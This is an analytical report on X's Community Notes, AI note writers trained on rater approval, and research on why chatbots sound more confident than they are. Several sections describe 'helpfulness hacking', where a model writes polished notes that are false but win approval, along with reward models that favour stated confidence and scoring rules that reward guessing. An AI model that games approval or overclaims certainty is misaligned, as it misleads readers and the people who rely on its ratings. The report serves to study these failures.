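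Notes that appealed to patriotism, attacked people for their associations or misrepresented the post tended to get lower ratings, while notes that oversimplified tended to get higher ones. The largest difference was for consequential oversimplification, roughly a slippery-slope argument. If one picks a note with this technique and a note without it at random, the first is more likely to have the higher rating, by a margin of 25.5 percentage points. Notes that named a single cause for something with several also tended to get higher ratings, by a margin of 11.5 points.

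This suggests raters may reward some overclaiming, but the evidence is indirect. A note has to simplify to fit the limit, and a classifier may mistake a clear explanation for an oversimplified one. Vague notes also received slightly higher ratings than others, so raters do not simply prefer the most definite-sounding notes.

### Raters who vote down good notes

Allen and colleagues assigned articles to their raters at random, which makes it hard for an organised group to swing a result. They warned that a system like Community Notes, in which people choose what to rate, could be more vulnerable. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* by running X's published algorithm on simulated ratings. They had invented the notes and raters, so they knew which notes deserved to appear.

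When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld only 1.3% of the helpful ones. The researchers then simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, with ratings spread as thinly as they are on X. The algorithm withheld more than 40% of the helpful notes in every scenario, even though all the raters were still honest. When notes were highly polarized, almost 80% of the notes it published were unhelpful.

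Truong and colleagues next added bad raters, who voted down any note that seemed good enough to display. X's algorithm removes raters who keep disagreeing with the consensus, and this worked while bad raters were few. Once they made up about 12% of all raters, or roughly 1,300 people in the simulation, they began to shift the consensus itself, and the algorithm could no longer distinguish them by their disagreement. The system then displayed no helpful notes. It still displayed a few unhelpful ones, much as before, so the main damage was that false posts went uncorrected. Coordinated raters who make up between 5% and 20% of the total can suppress notes with a particular slant.

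The simulation models only the core of the algorithm, so X's additional checks may make the real system more robust. It also doesn't estimate how common bad raters are. But a group could suppress a single note by making up a large enough share of the people who rate it, even if the group is less than 12% of all contributors. The Telegram campaign reported by Columbia Journalism Review seems to have attempted this.

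### Whether crowds correct overconfidence

A crowd's average rating can reflect doubt about an article. If half of a balanced group thinks the article is accurate and half thinks it isn't, the average lands near the middle of the scale. Allen and colleagues recommend that platforms use this average directly, showing lower-scoring articles to fewer people, instead of sorting articles into true and false. Community Notes uses ratings only to decide whether to display a note, not to adjust its wording. A note can therefore correct an overconfident claim that a video is fake, or replace it with an equally overconfident claim that the video is genuine.

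The reasons raters can give for marking a note unhelpful include "Sources do not support note", which covers overclaiming, and "Opinion or speculation", which could cover excessive hedging and might discourage a contributor from writing that a video is "probably" fake. Nobody seems to have tested directly how raters treat hedged notes. The closest study, by Yao and colleagues, compared 7,705 helpful and 2,091 unhelpful notes. It found that the helpful ones were more analytical and less emotional, but it did not measure certainty.

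Research on hedging in other kinds of writing is mixed. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) cites studies in which hedging made arguments less persuasive and their writers less credible, but also one in which hedging made descriptions of medical research more trustworthy. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), participants found hedged statements of scientific findings less credible than flat generalisations. They found past-tense statements, which report only what a particular study found, slightly more credible than the generalisations.

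If note raters respond the same way, contributors could avoid overclaiming without using hedges. A contributor writing a note on Netanyahu's coffee-shop video could report that three teams of experts "found no significant evidence of manipulation". That sounds firmer than "this video is probably real", without going beyond what the experts reported.

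## AI note writers trained on crowd approval

Since September 2025, X has let automated accounts write Community Notes alongside people. These AI note writers can only propose notes. Human contributors rate the notes, and the bridging algorithm scores them the same way it scores notes written by people. X's parent company, SpaceXAI, has also trained a note writer on past notes and ratings, making Community Notes the most direct case of an AI fact-checker learning from a crowd's approval.

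### The proposal to learn from ratings

Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed Reinforcement Learning from Community Feedback in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of the co-authors were members of X's Community Notes team. In ordinary post-training, a small group of people typically compares pairs of answers. Under this proposal, the training signal would come from thousands of raters who often disagree with each other.

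A reward model would learn to predict how different kinds of raters would judge a note. Software would combine those predictions into an expected note score, an estimate of the score that X compares with its 0.40 threshold. Training would then adjust the language model to write notes with higher expected scores. A note that pleased raters on the left but annoyed those on the right would score low, as it does on X.

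Li and colleagues also warned that if helpfulness ratings don't perfectly track accuracy, a model could learn "helpfulness hacking", writing polished, neutral-sounding notes that persuade raters but are false. More capable models could also assemble impressive evidence for nearly any claim. As one safeguard, they suggested having two AI systems argue over a note, one attacking its sources and the other defending them, before a person rates it.

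### How many notes an AI may write

Anyone with a verified email address and phone number can build an AI note writer, unless their X account already belongs to a human contributor. A new writer starts with practice notes that nobody rates. Miller and colleagues describe three automatic checks that X runs on the latest 50. None of them tests whether a note is true. At least 95% of the notes must have working links, and at least 98% must pass a filter for harassment and abuse. The last check uses ClaimOpinion, a small language model trained on past notes' statuses and on the reasons raters gave for their ratings. It estimates whether raters will like a note, based on whether the note addresses the post's claim and avoids opinion.

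Once X admits a writer, its daily limit depends on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − not helpful notes) / all counted notes

X calculates this over the writer's last 100 notes and over its notes from the last 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that a writer isn't penalized for correcting posts that few people see.

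| Notes rated Helpful, of 100 | Notes rated Not Helpful, of 100 | Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5% | 15 |
| 12 | 2 | 10% | 50 |
| 16 | 1 | 15% | 200 |
| 20 | 0 | 20% | 500 |

A writer with 20 helpful notes and no unhelpful ones has a hit rate of 20/100, or 20%, and may submit the maximum of 500 notes a day. One with 12 helpful and 2 unhelpful notes has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50. Doubling the hit rate from 10% to 20% multiplies the quota by ten. But a writer can't exceed five times its recent daily average, and its limit drops to two notes a day if eight of its last ten decided notes were Not Helpful.

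These standards are demanding. Human notes with at least ten ratings or a verdict have a hit rate of 1.4%, and an AI writer with that rate could submit only about five notes a day.

The formula also gives writers a reason to withhold some notes. A new note raises the hit rate only if its chance of a Helpful verdict, minus its chance of a Not Helpful one, exceeds the current hit rate. A writer with a 20% hit rate should therefore skip any note for which that difference is below 20 percentage points. To do that well, it needs calibrated predictions of whether raters will approve of a note, not of whether the note is true.

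The formula includes neither a note's accuracy nor its stated confidence. Suppose two writers each have 20 of 100 notes rated helpful and none rated unhelpful. The first writer's 20 helpful notes are all accurate, but five of the second's are wrong. Both may submit 500 notes a day, and at the same rates the second would show readers 25 wrong notes daily. The Brier score would penalize those errors, most heavily where the writer had claimed certainty. The quota formula treats a note calling a video "genuine" the same as one calling it "very likely genuine" if both reach the same status. Errors and overconfidence count against a writer only if raters notice and object.

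### Inside the Community Writer

SpaceXAI's own system, the Community Writer, is the largest user of the interface. It has to earn its quota like any other AI writer, and its code is public.

It first chooses posts. X sorts candidate posts into four feeds according to how strongly users have signalled that a note is needed, either by requesting one or by asking Grok whether the post is true. The smallest feed averages 428 posts a day and the largest 24,389. A program called the Notable Post Model then uses a post's text, engagement and author history to predict whether it will get a helpful note from anyone. This is what happened to the largest feed between June 2 and June 29, 2026.

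| Stage | Posts |
|---|---|
| In the largest feed | 682,889 |
| Kept by the Notable Post Model | 116,649 |
| Community Writer drafted a note | 76,787 |
| Community Writer submitted a note | 8,981 |
| Note became Helpful | 946 |

Most of the posts the model drops probably need no correction, or too few people would see one. But the model learns from whether a post received a helpful note, and a falsehood that splits raters along party lines doesn't get one either, so the model learns to drop both kinds of post. The filter also drops some posts that humans corrected successfully. The largest feed contained 73.4% of these posts before filtering and 55.8% after.

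This may be one reason political falsehoods still go uncorrected. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard found no note on 93.1% of the false midterm election claims it examined, although AI writers had been writing notes for a year. Human notes on such posts also often fail to win agreement, so the Notable Post Model can't be the whole explanation.

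Two models draft the notes. Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model, gets detailed instructions about when a correction is worthwhile. The other, CN Grok, is a version that SpaceXAI post-trained on Community Notes data, and it needs only brief instructions. Miller and colleagues say its training drew on what people had previously found helpful, but they don't say whether it followed the reward design that Li and colleagues had proposed. Both models can search the web and X, and both can abstain if the post isn't misleading or there isn't enough evidence.

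CN Grok's input also includes the sources that X users suggested most often when requesting a note. These are links to other X posts that the requesters think show why the flagged post is misleading. An exposé can therefore reach the model directly, though the model may still reject it.

Each model writes up to three drafts, and ClaimOpinion picks the one that raters are most likely to approve. The drafts then go through several filters. The Helpfulness Rejector, another specially trained version of Grok, predicts whether a note will be rated Helpful and applies a more lenient cut-off when more users have asked for a note. The Recent Context Rejector looks for patterns that caused the Community Writer's recent notes to fail.

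The Screenshot Rejector compares images of the post with images of the pages that the note cites. If a note claims that a photograph is old, one of its sources must show exactly the same photograph. This should catch some of the badly sourced notes that Wu and colleagues found raters approving. The comparison is less useful for a suspected AI-generated video, which often has no original to match.

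After submitting a note, the Community Writer checks its ratings every minute. Once the note has at least three, the Deletion Model estimates its chances from the ratings and the raters' reasons and viewpoints, and deletes it if it is likely to fail. Deleted notes still count towards the quota. Deletion saves raters time, but if the model is confident enough, three or four people's ratings can get an accurate note deleted before a broader group sees it.

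### The AI share of displayed notes

In under a year, AI writers went from a novelty to the source of most displayed notes. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in November, in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*, that an account called Zesty Walnut Grackle had written 1,143 notes since September, 174 of them helpful, more than any other contributor on both counts. Its success rate was 15%, compared with 24% (105 of 443) for the human with the second-most helpful notes.

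Three other sources help trace what happened next: the Columbia Journalism Review's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025); Purnell's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study for the think tank R Street Institute; and the newsletter Indicator.

| Period | AI writers counted | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 (CJR) | 8 accounts | 5–10% a day |
| September 2025 to March 2026 (Purnell) | 24 accounts | 13.9% |
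| First three weeks of May 2026 (Indicator) | 8 accounts | 50.3% |
| June 2–29, 2026 (Miller and colleagues) | Community Writer only | 52% |

In June, the Community Writer wrote 41% of proposed notes but received 22% of ratings. It used about a quarter as many ratings per helpful note as other writers did, partly because it deleted weak notes early. Its notes accounted for 55% of views of helpful notes.

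Indicator described the writers behind the May figure as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. In October, however, *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reported that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated Community Notes. Miller and colleagues also say that the Community Writer operates through several accounts. X designed Community Notes so that raters, rather than the company, would decide which corrections people see. Raters still do, but for about half of the displayed notes, a system run by X's parent company chose the post and wrote the text.

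AI writers seem to have added to human notes more than they replaced them, at least at first. Purnell found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month while AI output grew. By September 2026, X was displaying 86% more helpful notes a day than a year earlier. Of the posts with a helpful note in June, 42% had no note proposed by a person, and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

### A field test against human notes

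Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. Grok searched for evidence, and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini decided whether to write a note and drafted it. The system skipped 29.0% of posts because people seemed unlikely to find them misleading, and another 6.9% for lack of evidence. It published 1,614 notes. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts.

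X displayed 13.07% of the AI's notes and 18.02% of the human ones, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. X offered posts to AI writers only after enough users had flagged them, so on posts with both kinds of note, two-thirds of the human notes had appeared first. Human notes had a median of 51 ratings and AI notes had 22.

That difference can determine whether X displays a note. Under Laprevotte's formula for the penalty on notes with few ratings, the same leftover approval of 0.5 gives a note a score of 0.43 after 51 ratings but 0.36 after 22, so X would display the note with 51 ratings but not with 22.

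Individual ratings are less sensitive to exposure, and they favoured the AI. On a scale from 0 (Not Helpful) to 1 (Helpful), politically neutral and left-leaning raters each scored AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while the estimated advantage among right-leaning raters was only about 0.01. AI notes did better on average across the spectrum, as Li and Bakker emphasise, but bridging needs support from both sides, and right-leaning raters barely favoured them. The AI's sources may have contributed, since it cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes far more often than people did.

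To compare notes with similar exposure, Li and Bakker also recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. This AI writer's notes still scored slightly higher on average than human notes (0.21 against 0.18). The difference in the share that would have qualified for display (2.40% against 1.89%) could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on one post, the ratings were equal 71% of the time, and the AI note was rated higher in 54% of the remaining cases.

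The AI notes' advantage over human notes was largest for text posts and smaller for images and videos. It was strong for health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, but raters saw little or no improvement on posts about AI-generated content, the topic most relevant to authenticity claims. Li and Bakker note that their system lacked specialised tools such as reverse image search.

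### Approval for tone and sources

Purnell's results look much better for AI. X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human notes over seven months. Among notes with a verdict, 88.8% of AI notes and 68.5% of human notes were rated Helpful.

Some of this gap comes from what each group writes. All AI notes in the data called the post misleading, since the interface apparently doesn't let AI writers confirm that a post is accurate. Only 82.4% of human notes did so, and excluding the rest, which X doesn't display, raises the human display rate to about 10.9%. The choice of posts may matter even more. In Li and Bakker's test, human notes on posts that an AI writer had also selected were displayed 18.0% of the time, the same as the AI rate in Purnell's data. The two studies cover somewhat different periods and writers, but the match suggests that much of the AI advantage could come from working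 on posts where any decent note has a good chance of being displayed.

Raters' reasons for Not Helpful ratings are more revealing. Purnell reports how often they gave each one. Multiplying that frequency by the share of ratings that were Not Helpful (31.8% for AI notes and 35.3% for human ones) gives the number of complaints of each kind per 100 ratings.

| Complaint | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
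| Note not needed | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Incorrect | 10.1 | 11.2 |
| Opinion or speculation | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Argumentative or biased | 6.7 | 11.8 |

Raters complained about argumentative or biased language 43% less often on AI notes than on human notes, and about opinion or speculation 35% less often, but they complained that the note was wrong only 9% less often. The comparison isn't exact because the human figures include notes that defended posts. Li and Bakker found a similar pattern on matched posts. Raters praised the AI's sources more and objected less to its tone, but the share of critical ratings that called a note incorrect was nearly the same for AI and human notes.

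Community Notes rewards nearly the opposite tone from the feed. An exposé gains from outrage and certainty, but a note writer loses approval by sounding angry or opinionated. In Purnell's data, AI notes averaged 2.2 links and human notes 1.4. In Li and Bakker's test, AI notes cited websites with slightly better ratings for factual reporting than human notes did, and cited Snopes more than five times as often. Training an AI on this approval therefore gives it an incentive to rely on professional journalism. The 29 fact-checkers interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* saw AI note writers as supporting their work, not replacing it.

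The main weakness raters identified was unnecessary correction. Purnell describes AI notes that corrected jokes, or stated that a public figure was in Germany when the post was about what people had discussed at a conference there. These notes were true, but they treated posts as deceptive when they weren't. An AI writer that can only flag posts as misleading will make this mistake more easily than one that can also answer that a post is fine.

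AI writers also labelled posts as manipulated media in 39.4% of their notes, compared with 13.3% for people. Purnell attributes this to AI's natural advantage in detecting altered images, but Li and Bakker's results offer little support for that. Users may ask for notes on suspicious pictures more often than human contributors choose to write about them. Some of the labels could also be false alarms. Purnell's data record whether raters approved of the notes, not whether the pictures were manipulated.

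### Revising notes with human feedback

If AI writers misjudge context, human suggestions might help. In February 2026, X introduced collaborative notes, which an AI drafts and revises in response to ratings and written suggestions. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions produced by early May, covering 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

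Feedback improved the notes. Final versions scored higher than first drafts on average, although scores often fell from one version to the next. The AI adopted 37.7% of suggestions that criticised a source but only 1.2% of those that expressed a personal value judgment. The helpfulness score rose by about 0.085 after revisions that took up a challenge to the draft's main claim, adjusting for the starting score and the number of suggestions. Gains were smaller when suggestions came from people with extreme political views.

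Almost half of the suggestions were unverifiable: they contained neither a link nor a claim that anyone could check. When the AI adopted a suggestion, whether it was verifiable made no clear difference to how much the score improved. This is a reason to be cautious about using the score as a measure of truth, but a weak one, because the analysis covers only 285 revisions and a contributor can be right without providing a link.

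Only 1.8% of collaborative notes became Helpful, compared with 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes. The most likely reason is a shortage of raters. Even counting everyone who rated any version, the median collaborative note had five raters, half the practical minimum for display. Each revision counts as a new note and starts with no ratings, and fewer than half of the people who rated the first version rated the second. The posts may also have been harder cases, since 76.5% of them had attracted no other notes.

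### Whether approval keeps notes accurate

An example with invented numbers shows how training on approval could drift from accuracy. Suppose that 80% of an AI writer's notes are accurate, and that raters approve 60% of the accurate notes and 30% of the inaccurate ones. Out of 100 notes, raters approve 54, including 6 inaccurate ones. The developer can then improve the writer in one of two ways.

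| Change to the writer | Notes approved, of 100 | Inaccurate notes approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 6 |
| Accuracy rises from 80% to 95% | 58.5 | 1.5 |
| Better style adds 20 points to every note's chance of approval | 74 | 10 |

Improving style adds 20 approvals, while improving accuracy adds only 4.5. Training on approval would therefore favour style, and more inaccurate notes would reach readers. The size of the problem depends on how well raters spot errors. If they approved only 5% of inaccurate notes, the same gain in accuracy would add about 8 approvals instead of 4.5.

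The audit of health notes by Wu and colleagues showed that real raters distinguish good notes from bad ones to some extent. Training an AI writer on their approval should therefore generally improve its notes at first. The danger grows as the writer is further optimised for approval, because a system that drafts several notes, picks the one raters are most likely to approve and learns from the results will also learn to produce whatever raters reward besides accuracy.

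Raters have also stopped some AI errors. CJR found numerous AI notes that were inaccurate or missed crucial context, including one that assumed Donald Trump's presidency had ended for good in January 2021. Raters kept the notes CJR describes from being displayed.

That didn't always prevent harm. In October 2025, Zesty Walnut Grackle proposed a note dating an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. The video was genuine and new. Raters never approved the note, but a screenshot of it spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on it in a post that he later deleted. The AI writer eventually corrected itself. The quota formula penalizes a false alarm like this no more than any other note that fails to become Helpful.

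There appears to be no independent audit of how often AI-written notes are accurate. Li and Bakker, Purnell, and De and colleagues all measured ratings. Miller and colleagues describe Community Notes as accurate, as does Laprevotte, but both cite the study of COVID-19 vaccine notes from 2022 and 2023, before X admitted AI writers. CJR collected examples but did not calculate an error rate.

An audit could be small. In June 2026, the Community Writer's helpful notes appeared on about 130 posts a day, so two days would provide more notes than the vaccine study examined. Checkers would need to judge these notes alongside human notes on similar posts, without knowing who wrote each one. The sample would also need plenty of notes on disputed pictures and videos, since accuracy on vaccines is little evidence of accuracy on visual media.

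On a random 10% of posts, the Community Writer could submit notes by both Grok 4.20 and CN Grok if both notes had passed its filters. Fact-checking these pairs would help show whether training on crowd approval makes notes more or less accurate. The two models also have different instructions, so a cleaner test would give them the same ones. It would also include the drafts that the filters rejected.

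Researchers could test the effect on stated certainty even more easily, because X lets developers submit any draft to ClaimOpinion for a score. They could write pairs of notes that differ only in a word such as "probably" and compare the scores. If the hedged versions consistently scored lower, even when the evidence justified the hedge, the Community Writer would be discarding expressions of doubt before any human rater saw them.

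## How chatbots come to sound surer than they are

When someone asks a chatbot whether a video is real, no other users rate the answer before it appears, so the person has to judge it by how confident the chatbot sounds. Chatbots often sound more confident than their accuracy justifies. Viral exposés can't explain all of this overconfidence, because chatbots also overclaim about mathematics and trivia, where exposés are unlikely to be the cause.

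### Overconfidence in recent models

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of proving or disproving. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it succeeded about 10% of the time. Its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.351, and it would have scored about 0.09 by stating 10% every time. The test exaggerates the model's overconfidence because the model chose the conjectures itself. A conjecture whose chances it happened to overestimate was more likely to clear the 50% bar, so overestimates were bound to be common in the sample.

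On less unusual questions, the gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller, and it varies between developers. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited AI agents that answer questions from evidence. When the evidence was clean, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave 123 answers with at least 90% confidence. Its confidence in those answers averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of them were right. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Calibration also varies by task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, while some other models were overconfident by more than 20 points.

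ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some were unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. With four options, someone who guesses and always claims 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five models did worse than that, and the worst, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), who had internet access and a minute per question. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, so a model's training doesn't inevitably make it overclaim.

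### Before and after post-training

Researchers have known since at least 2023 that post-training can damage calibration. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints a chart from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model assigned to multiple-choice answers closely matched how often those answers were right, but the match was worse afterwards.

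In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) repeated the comparison on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, using MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions from 57 subjects. They tested each model before post-training (the base model), after post-training, and after post-training with the question and answer laid out as a chat. In each case they computed the calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy once answers are grouped by similar confidence. Averaging their results over the six models gives these errors, in percentage points.

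| How the researchers measured confidence | Base model | After post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability assigned to each answer letter | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| Probability assigned to "true" when asked if an answer is correct | 9.6 | 27.2 | 28.8 |
| Percentage the model states | 39.3 | 54.8 | 60.8 |

In the first two rows, about 70% of the final error appears only after the base stage, mostly from post-training and a little from the chat format. In the third row, nearly two-thirds of the error is already in the base model, before any rater has seen an answer.

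For the third row, the researchers asked about all four options for each question. Only one option in four is correct, so a model that answered "80%" every time would be off by 55 points. A base model may produce whatever number usually follows such a question in writing, which would be imitation, but not necessarily of overconfident people. The first row is limited because exam questions have settled answers that the web mostly gets right. A base model could be well calibrated on them but badly calibrated on whether a video is real when most posts wrongly call it fake.

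### What a model computes and what it writes

The table also shows how far a model's stated confidence can differ from the probabilities behind its answers. The tone of an answer can differ from both. Ghafouri and colleagues found only a weak correlation between GPT-4's certainty about political claims and the assertiveness of its explanations. The certainty scores varied widely, but the assertiveness scores bunched near the middle of the scale, so the explanations sounded about equally sure regardless of the certainty score. The certainty scores were based on a number that GPT-4 had stated, so probabilities taken directly from the model might match its wording better or worse.

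*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identified a small set of components inside models that raise the stated confidence score whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting ten of them improved calibration considerably. All the models had already been through post-training, so the experiment can't show which stage of training produced these components.

Confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models identical answers, either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the gap was 8 to 22 points. The researchers attributed all four options to the models in turn, including the wrong ones, so the higher confidence didn't depend on the models having reached those answers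 themselves. Only one option could be right, yet the models' confidence in the four added up to between about 198% and 315%. Someone who asks a chatbot "are you sure?" about its last reply may therefore get a more confident answer than someone who pastes the same reply into a new conversation and asks whether it is correct.

### Imitation of assertive text

A model can learn to sound certain from writers who were right to be certain. Reference works state a person's birthday without adding "probably". Kalai and colleagues show that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Such a model might be well calibrated, spreading its probability over many possible dates, and still state one of them as flatly as its sources would. The reader then sees a confident mistake,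 although neither the sources nor the model's probabilities were overconfident.

Experiments confirm that changing a model's training text changes how it words its answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), researchers sampled a model's answers, added hedges that matched its own uncertainty, and trained it further on the result to change how it hedges without changing what it asserts. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) reports that most models hedge poorly by default and do better after similar training or explicit instructions. The certainty of training text can therefore affect a model's tone separately from its knowledge, but these experiments don't show that web posts had this effect, because examples chosen for the purpose and added at the end of training may have far more influence than ordinary posts at the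 beginning.

Some web text would even teach a model to hedge. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) examined a popular training dataset and found that expressions of uncertainty were associated with answers on question-and-answer sites, and expressions of certainty with questions. A model that copied those sites would answer with "I think it's" fairly often.

In *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) tried to trace a model's stated confidence back to particular training documents. For each question, their method retrieves ten documents that share words with the question and answer, and ten that share words with the request for a confidence score. It then estimates each document's influence by checking whether training on that document would change the model in the same direction as training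 on the model's stated confidence.

For the model OLMo2-13B, documents about the question won about 44% of comparisons against documents about confidence (a win-to-loss ratio of 0.78). For two smaller models, they won about 59% (OLMo2-7B, a ratio of 1.42) and 54% (OLMo-7B, a ratio of 1.16). Xia and colleagues conclude that models may learn how to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

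The evidence for that is thin. The ratios barely changed when the researchers left the stated confidence out of the calculation. They take this to mean the method is robust, but the method may instead be detecting which documents resemble the prompt, not why a model stated 90% instead of 60%. Because it retrieves documents by shared words, it also can't distinguish a boastful post from a statistics textbook if both contain the word "confidence".

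Models seem to be more overconfident than people, so copying human overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain theirs. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested people and five models on yes-or-no reasoning questions, which were generated by software so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. People were 70% confident on average and got 66% right, overestimating their accuracy by 4 points. The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1 and are now old, overestimated theirs by 20 to 60 points.

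People's overconfidence also disappeared as their stated confidence fell, while that of GPT-4o and o1 grew. People who said they were 100% sure were right 81% of the time, and those who gave themselves a 50% chance of being right were right 54% of the time. For the two models, each 10-point drop in stated confidence went with a drop in accuracy of about 25 points, so their overconfidence grew by about 15 points each time.

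This is good evidence that models don't simply copy human judgment, but weaker evidence that they don't copy what people post. Sun's participants had no audience to impress, so a model trained on posts would probably learn from more confident judgments than theirs.

### Raters who mark down hedges

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) compared versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 before and after training on human feedback. The base versions used more hedges than expressions of certainty, while the versions trained on feedback used more expressions of certainty than hedges. This difference is hard to explain as imitation of web text, since the base versions were trained purely to imitate it.

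Zhou and colleagues also tested a public reward model, which predicts raters' preferences. They gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by the opening words of an answer. On average, plain openings scored 4.03, openings that expressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

The human choices used to train that reward model show a weaker version of the same pattern. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the texts that raters preferred and 5.02% of those they rejected. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the preferred texts (2.72% against 2.95%). Much like the readers of *New York Times* comments, the raters penalized hedging but didn't reward emphasis. But a model can seem sure without emphasis. In another of Zhou's experiments, people relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

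The raters may have had a good reason to reject hedged answers. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty, 53% of the emphatic answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who judged answers only on accuracy would also have rejected hedged answers more often than emphatic ones.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ruled out this explanation for reward models by comparing identical answers. They gave one copy of each answer a random confidence score from 7 to 10 out of 10, and the other a score from 0 to 3. Reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the original dataset marked the answer as the worse of a pair. Datasets for training reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so raters probably didn't teach this preference directly. The models presumably generalised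 it from something else, such as raters' dislike of hedges.

How developers train the model determines whether this bias reaches the finished version. The table shows results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The last column is accuracy plus calibration error, which equals the average stated confidence if all of the error is overconfidence.

| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Implied confidence |
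|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 71.8% | 20.8 | 92.6% |
| Reward training, ordinary prompts | 76.4% | 17.3 | 93.7% |
| Reward training, some prompts ask for confidence | 77.5% | 22.2 | 99.7% |
| The same, with the reward model's bias corrected | 77.1% | 12.1 | 89.1% |

With ordinary prompts, calibration improved slightly, because accuracy rose faster than confidence. When some prompts also asked for a confidence score, the reward model's bias toward high scores took effect, and the language model ended up claiming almost total certainty throughout. Correcting the bias cut the calibration error nearly in half with almost no loss of accuracy, which is strong evidence that the bias was the cause. But Leng and colleagues overstate the effect of ordinary reward training when they write that it worsens calibration. For Llama 3 8B, tested on six benchmarks with two prompting methods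 each, the error fell in 9 of 12 cases.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed Tulu 3 8B, an open model built on Llama 3.1, through each stage of its post-training. Confident errors rose at every stage, from about 0.3% in the base model to 2.8% after training on preferences and 3.8% after the final stage. They rose in the final stage even though it rewarded the model for answers that software had checked were right, rather than using preferences.

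### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing an answer correctly. If a right answer scores 1 point and a wrong one scores 0, a guess scores 0.2 points on average. Declining to answer scores 0, so guessing is always better on average. If a wrong answer loses 1 point instead, the same guess averages 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points, and answering is better than declining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

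Kalai and colleagues generalise this. If a test should reward answers only above a confidence of *t*, a wrong answer should cost *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) points from answering, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points, and for 90% it is 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

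| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Most tests resemble the first column. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks, tests that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave partial credit at best.

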